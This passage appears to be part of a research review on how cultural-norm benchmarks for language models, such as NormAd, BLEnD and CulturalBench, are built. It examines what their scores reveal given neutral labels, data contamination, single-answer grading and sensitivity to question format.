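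The table shows what each kind of data changed. The tests and models differ between rows, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

| Training data | Amount | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural items from general data (*The Culture Funnel*) | 474,800 examples, mostly translations | Etiquette +0.2 points, everyday knowledge −0.8, mathematics −5.0 |
| General data with cultural markers (*The Culture Funnel*) | 3.1 million examples | Etiquette +8.0 points when answering directly, −3.9 after reasoning; everyday knowledge −1.0 |
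| Text in Indian languages (Agarwal and colleagues) | Differs by model | Knowledge of India between −12 and +3 points |
| Survey answers with norms and stories (Adilazuarda and colleagues) | 27 to 239 NormAd items per culture, plus the survey | Classifying offensive text: Llama +11 points, Gemma and Qwen no gain |
| Scenarios paired with the norm (*NORMCRAFT*) | 1,290 examples from 610 norms | Coverage +4 points on SafeWorld and +14 on CultureBank, compared with an untrained generator |
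| Scenarios with model answers (Arif and colleagues) | 5,984 examples from 67 countries | Matches with the documented norm: +5 to +12 points on those countries, +4 to +8 on others |
| Good and bad replies about taarof (Gohari Sadr and colleagues) | 532 instances | Right replies where taarof applies: 37 to 79 percent with DPO |

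## How far can the tests of cultural norms be trusted?

*The Culture Funnel* and Agarwal and colleagues both used NormAd, a test of etiquette, to measure what training had changed. The test's design seems to distinguish not knowing a norm from reasoning badly with it.

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, took the etiquette norms of 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into about 2,600 short stories. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, and can answer yes, no or neither. The story never names a place. The prompt supplies the cultural context separately, in one of three forms:

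- the country alone, here Egypt
- the country and a value, here appreciation for the host's effort
- the explicit rule, here that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation

The correct answer is no. When the prompt states the rule, a model can answer without knowing anything about Egypt, by comparing the rule with what Michael did. When the prompt gives only the country, the model also has to recall the norm. A model that does well with the rule but badly with only the country therefore seems to lack knowledge, while mistakes it makes even with the rule look like faulty reasoning. The middle condition is harder to interpret because the value it gives, appreciation for the host's effort, is a good reason to clear the plate and may lead a model to the wrong answer.

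| Who answered | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in 2024 | 51–56% | 59–63% | up to 87.6% |
| Five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, 2026 test | 52.1% | 58.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 71.5% | 92.8% |
| People | – | 91.6% | 95.6% |

The 87.6 percent is GPT-4's score, and GPT-4 had an advantage because GPT-4 models also wrote and filtered the stories. The next best model, Mistral-7B, scored 81.8 percent. The human scores come from small groups. Two graduate students were given the rule and judged 480 stories. Students from India, China and South Korea were given the value and judged stories about their own countries, 12 per country. There is no human score for judging the stories given only the country.

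### What "neither" means

The 2026 scores come from *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, an audit in which Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a corrected release of NormAd. The right answer is yes for 943 of the release's 2,615 stories, no for 875 and neither for 797.

Rao and colleagues made these neutral stories, for which the correct answer is "neither", by pairing a story with an unrelated rule from a different group of cultures. In one, a guest greets a host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old clothes. "Neither" is correct because a rule about clothes doesn't settle whether the guest was polite, though most people would take the answer to mean that the behaviour is borderline.

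When the prompt gives only a country, it leaves out the rule about clothes. The model then has to say whether thanking the host was acceptable in a story set in Peru. "Yes" is the sensible answer, but NormAd marks it wrong. The original release gave a different country for these stories but also left out the rule, so the 2024 scores probably have the same problem.

Neutral stories make up 30.5 percent of the test. A model given only the country would score just 69.5 percent if it judged all the other stories correctly and gave a sensible yes or no to the neutral ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this pattern. It never answered "neither" to a neutral story, but the audit's figures imply that it got 94 percent of the others right.

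Averaged over all seven models, a little over half of the gap between scores with the rule and scores with the country comes from the neutral stories. On the stories whose answer is yes or no, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores about 94 percent with the country and 97 percent with the rule, so it lacks little of the knowledge they require. Its gap on the full test is 27.5 points, which on its own would suggest that it doesn't know a large share of the norms. GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered without reasoning first, scores 80 percent with the country and 97 percent with the rule on the yes-or-no stories, so it does seem to lack some norms or fail to retrieve them.

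Singh and colleagues also tested separately whether models could tell if the norm applies to the story and if the behaviour conforms to it. They scored each on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models were given only the country instead of the rule, the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.05 for whether the norm applies, and from 0.88 to 0.53 for whether the behaviour conforms. The near-zero score reflects the test more than the models, because nobody can tell whether a rule applies without seeing it.

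The results when the models were shown the rule are more informative about the models. The five open models said that a relevant rule didn't apply 38 percentage points more often when the behaviour broke the rule than when it followed it. For the two commercial models, the difference was under 1 point. The small models seem to confuse "this rule is irrelevant" with "this behaviour is wrong". When one of them, Gemma 4, was asked to write a short rationale before answering, the difference fell from 56 to 15 points.

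Better instructions only partly fixed the problem. Defining "neither" in the prompt raised the share of neutral stories that models recognised by 33 points when they had the rule, but lowered their accuracy on the other stories by 13 points. A vague sentence that allowed the answer without defining it raised the share of neutral stories recognised by 19 points. NormAd scores therefore depend partly on how readily a model answers "neither", and training can change that without teaching any norms. The 8-point gain from cultural markers in *The Culture Funnel* may include such a change, unless the paper left out the neutral stories.

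The audit covers only one test, NormAd, and Singh and colleagues didn't ask people to relabel the stories. But other tests have this problem too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread weaknesses in construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### Two tests of knowledge

The questions in BLEnD and CulturalBench are about what people in a place usually do, and most concern habits and facts more than rules of conduct. Neither benchmark is designed to separate knowledge from reasoning.

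For BLEnD, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and put them to people from 16 countries and regions. In the short-answer version, a model's answer counts as correct if any local respondent gave it, so the test allows for some variety. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other places, so a default answer that suits everywhere is less useful.

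The original models averaged 79 percent on short answers about the United States in English and 12 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic. Scores have since risen a great deal. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition between research teams, GPT-4.1 scored 87.9 percent on the first version of BLEnD, apparently on its multiple-choice questions, and the best system scored 98.5 percent. The top two systems got at least 96 percent of the Amharic questions right, while the third got 70 percent. The first version has been public since 2024, so the highest scores may partly reflect access to its answers.

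For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions about their own cultures that a language model would get wrong. Five people from the region then answered each question, and the researchers kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed. Selecting for agreement in this way probably explains part of the human score of 92.4 percent.

A model can also answer some CulturalBench questions correctly just by matching the options to the country's name. Chiu and colleagues wrote a simple program that ignored the question and chose the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name. It scored 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model that associates chopsticks with China can therefore score above chance on such questions without knowing when people use them.

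### What each design can rule out

The studies of cultural norms use six main designs to separate explanations for a model's answer, and each excludes a different one.

| Test design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training text, as in MEMOed | That the model never had a chance to read about a custom, if the search finds it | Whether that text caused the answer; norms in wording that the search misses |
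| Adding the negation of each statement, as in *CultureForest* | A habit of agreeing with everything | Lucky guesses; whether the model would think of the norm unprompted |
| Stating the true norm in the prompt | Ignorance, as the cause of any mistakes that remain | Whether those mistakes come from the model or from flawed questions |
| Reversing the norm | Stored knowledge of the norm, as the reason a model follows the reversed version | Whether the model believes the prompt or just goes along with it |
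| Testing on countries left out of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples from those countries, as the source of a gain | Knowledge from pretraining; similar norms in other countries; a better default |
| Asking for free-text answers | Choosing by elimination or from cues in the options | Whether the model knew a norm that it didn't mention; errors by the judge |

None of these designs rules out a default answer that the model gives whatever the country. Ruling that out requires also asking the question without naming a country. This control can overturn a conclusion, as it did for the Llama model that Arif and colleagues fine-tuned. The model's gain on unseen countries probably came mostly from a better default answer rather than from the transfer between cultures that it seemed to show.

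Similar designs can also test different things. CultureLens states a reversed norm in the prompt, which tests whether a model follows a false statement. Testing inference requires a reversed norm that the prompt never states, as in Liu and colleagues' simulated conversations.

A corpus search that finds nothing is the most direct evidence against recall, but it is convincing only for customs with a searchable name.

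### One source behind several tests

The Cultural Atlas is the source for NormAd, CultureForest and CultureLens, and TaarofBench also draws on it. If an Atlas profile is out of date, the same correct answer could lose marks in several tests.

The Cultural Atlas is also public, so models have probably trained on it. The test can still measure knowledge, because a model that learned from the site not to open a gift in front of the giver does know the norm. But having trained on the site weakens any claim that the model inferred the norm, and the score may overstate how well the model knows customs that the site doesn't cover.

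However, a model can't always recall a page it was trained on. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) tests knowledge of Danish culture with questions drawn from Wikipedia, and models did poorly even though they had almost certainly trained on it. This fits the evidence that models forget facts that appear rarely in their training data.

Leaks of the test questions themselves are a more serious problem, because a model can then answer correctly without knowing the norm in any other context. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 general benchmarks and found that some models, even before assistant training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. Giving no credit for leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

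Training a model on a translated test can raise its score on the original. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four open models all did better on English questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, after being trained on Arabic versions of them. The study isn't about cultural norms, but many cultural tests are public and exist in several languages, so the same thing could easily happen with them.

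The 90-society survey that Eriksson and colleagues used offers a check from outside the Cultural Atlas. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92 percent of *CultureForest*'s Easy questions right, but its estimates of how societies differ on a given behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the survey. The shared source can't explain the whole gap, because ranking 90 societies is much harder than rejecting three unsuitable greetings.

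Most of the survey's respondents were university students, a weakness that seems to matter little for the result. In 54 societies with enough students to compare, the students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, and asking GPT-5 to predict the ratings of students in particular raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. But a sample made up mostly of students can't show how far they differ from the rest of the country.

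### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Nearly all of these tests treat a country as a culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that this is because the field lacks a theory of culture. They reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Thirty-six percent of the papers used nationality to define cultures, and 28 percent reported that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

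Their deeper objection is to collections of cultural facts taken from what people write about cultures. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", while other Americans call it "soda". That is a habit, and the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate piece of culture. A collection of statements about Midwesterners records the belief. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such collections can only convey stereotypes, because they leave out habits that nobody remarks on and keep beliefs that no longer fit. Pittsburgh, for example, still has the image of an unpretentious working-class city, although many of its residents now work in health care or universities.

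The survey results partly support this. Across the 15 behaviours, models captured differences between societies much better for those that objectors tended to call vulgar (correlation 0.88). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about vulgar conduct. If so, the models do best on the behaviours people write about more. But nobody has measured how often people write about each behaviour.

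Still, we can't conclude that models learn only stereotypes about cultures. A widely repeated belief can be true (Finns do take off their shoes indoors, for example), and researchers can check it with surveys or local reviewers. Models also train on novels and conversations, which show people following norms without commenting on them. The objection about stereotypes applies more directly to the Cultural Atlas, because its profiles describe each culture for outsiders, although people from the community help write and review them.

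Zhou and colleagues propose aiming for localisation instead of general cultural competence. Developers would first specify what a system is for and who will use it. For a health chatbot, how well users understand medical terms may matter more than their nationality. Tests designed this way would be easier to interpret, but a test built for one clinic's patients would reveal little about a general assistant, which has to advise people its developers didn't anticipate. Rao and colleagues instead suggest letting users specify their own norms and values. The system then wouldn't have to guess these from nationality, but this doesn't help someone who is asking because they don't know the norm.

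Dropping countries altogether would also lose information. On BLEnD, GPT-4's scores for South and North Korea differed by 32 points, although the questions for both were in Korean. Tests that use a different language for each country can't make such comparisons. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own design and proposes comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

### One documented answer

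In most of these studies, a model judge grades free-text answers against the documented norm. Judges can apply a written norm quite consistently. In *CRISP* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers to questions about culturally appropriate behaviour with the relevant norm as a reference. Its agreement with human raters was 0.73, and the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

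Such agreement doesn't show that the norm is right, or that other answers are wrong. Native Persian speakers would lose marks on almost a fifth of the TaarofBench scenarios that call for taarof. On BLEnD, an average of 3.16 of the five local respondents gave the most common answer to a question, so a test that accepted only that answer would often reject what other local people say.

CulturalBench has 142 questions with more than one correct answer. For example, chopsticks and spoons are both correct answers to a question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. When models had to judge every option separately, they got 21 percent of these questions right on average, compared with 50 percent of the questions with a single answer. A test that allows only one answer per question would not detect this difficulty with multiple answers, and might give higher scores to models that have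 it.

Reducing a culture's views to a single answer also hides change over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) cites surveys in Bangladesh in which the share of respondents who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018. "Very bad" was the most common answer both times, so a test based on the most common answer would show no change. The documented norms in these tests similarly don't show how widely they are held. "Guests should leave some food," for example, could describe nearly every Egyptian household or a little over half of them.

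### The same question in another format

Models usually score lower when they write an answer than when they choose one, and researchers often conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate cultural knowledge. In CultureLens, the prompt with the country alone gave these results:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 51% | 67% | 75% |
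| Free text | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |

The correction assumes that a model has learned the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks between two answers at random on the rest, so its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. This is crude, because a model that has learned nothing about a country still favours a default answer. But after the correction there is no consistent gap between the formats, so lucky guesses may explain most of the difference in this test.

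Requiring several right answers per question has the opposite effect. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6 percent on CulturalBench when it chose one of four options, and 61.4 percent when it had to judge all four correctly. The scoring alone could explain the drop, as at *CultureForest*'s Medium level. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right about 61 percent of the time.

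Changing a test's format can reverse the apparent direction of a model's mistakes. In ScopeBench, Liang and colleagues asked models to label norms as universal or local. GPT-4.1 labelled 70 percent of the universal norms as local, while no model labelled more than 8 percent of the local customs as universal. When they instead asked about one country at a time, models almost never tied a universal norm to a particular country, but attributed up to 33 percent of local customs to the wrong country.

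Liang and colleagues interpret this as a reversal from underestimating the scope of norms to overestimating it. Part of the reversal comes from how they count errors. In the labelling task, overestimating means calling a custom universal. In the country-by-country task, attributing a custom to just one extra country counts as overestimating. That is a much smaller mistake, and sometimes not a mistake, since neighbouring countries share customs.

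Measures based on opinion surveys are especially sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of an option's full text, often shifted the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. A study could therefore report that a model leans towards one country's views even though another layout would have given a different result.

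Khan and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above those in others. The model again ranked the countries when it had to prefer one, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when it had that option. Khan and colleagues don't conclude that cultural evaluation is fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results.

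Alignment scores can mislead even when a model's answers are stable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar value profiles for every country, close to the middle of nearly every scale. Such a model will seem well aligned with any country whose people hold average views, even though it gives similar answers for every other country. The paper therefore adjusts its scores for how far the model's answers move from the global average.

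Findings on the effect of question format are mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' survey answers looked close to random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural alignment was stronger in free text, and a third in which models were fairly consistent across formats.

Models' ratings of everyday norms may depend less on how a question is asked than their opinions do. Eriksson and colleagues changed both the wording of their question and the response scale for four models, and in every version the models underestimated the differences between societies. One reason may be that their question asks a model to estimate how a named group would rate something, which has a measurable answer, while an opinion survey asks for a preference that the model may not have.
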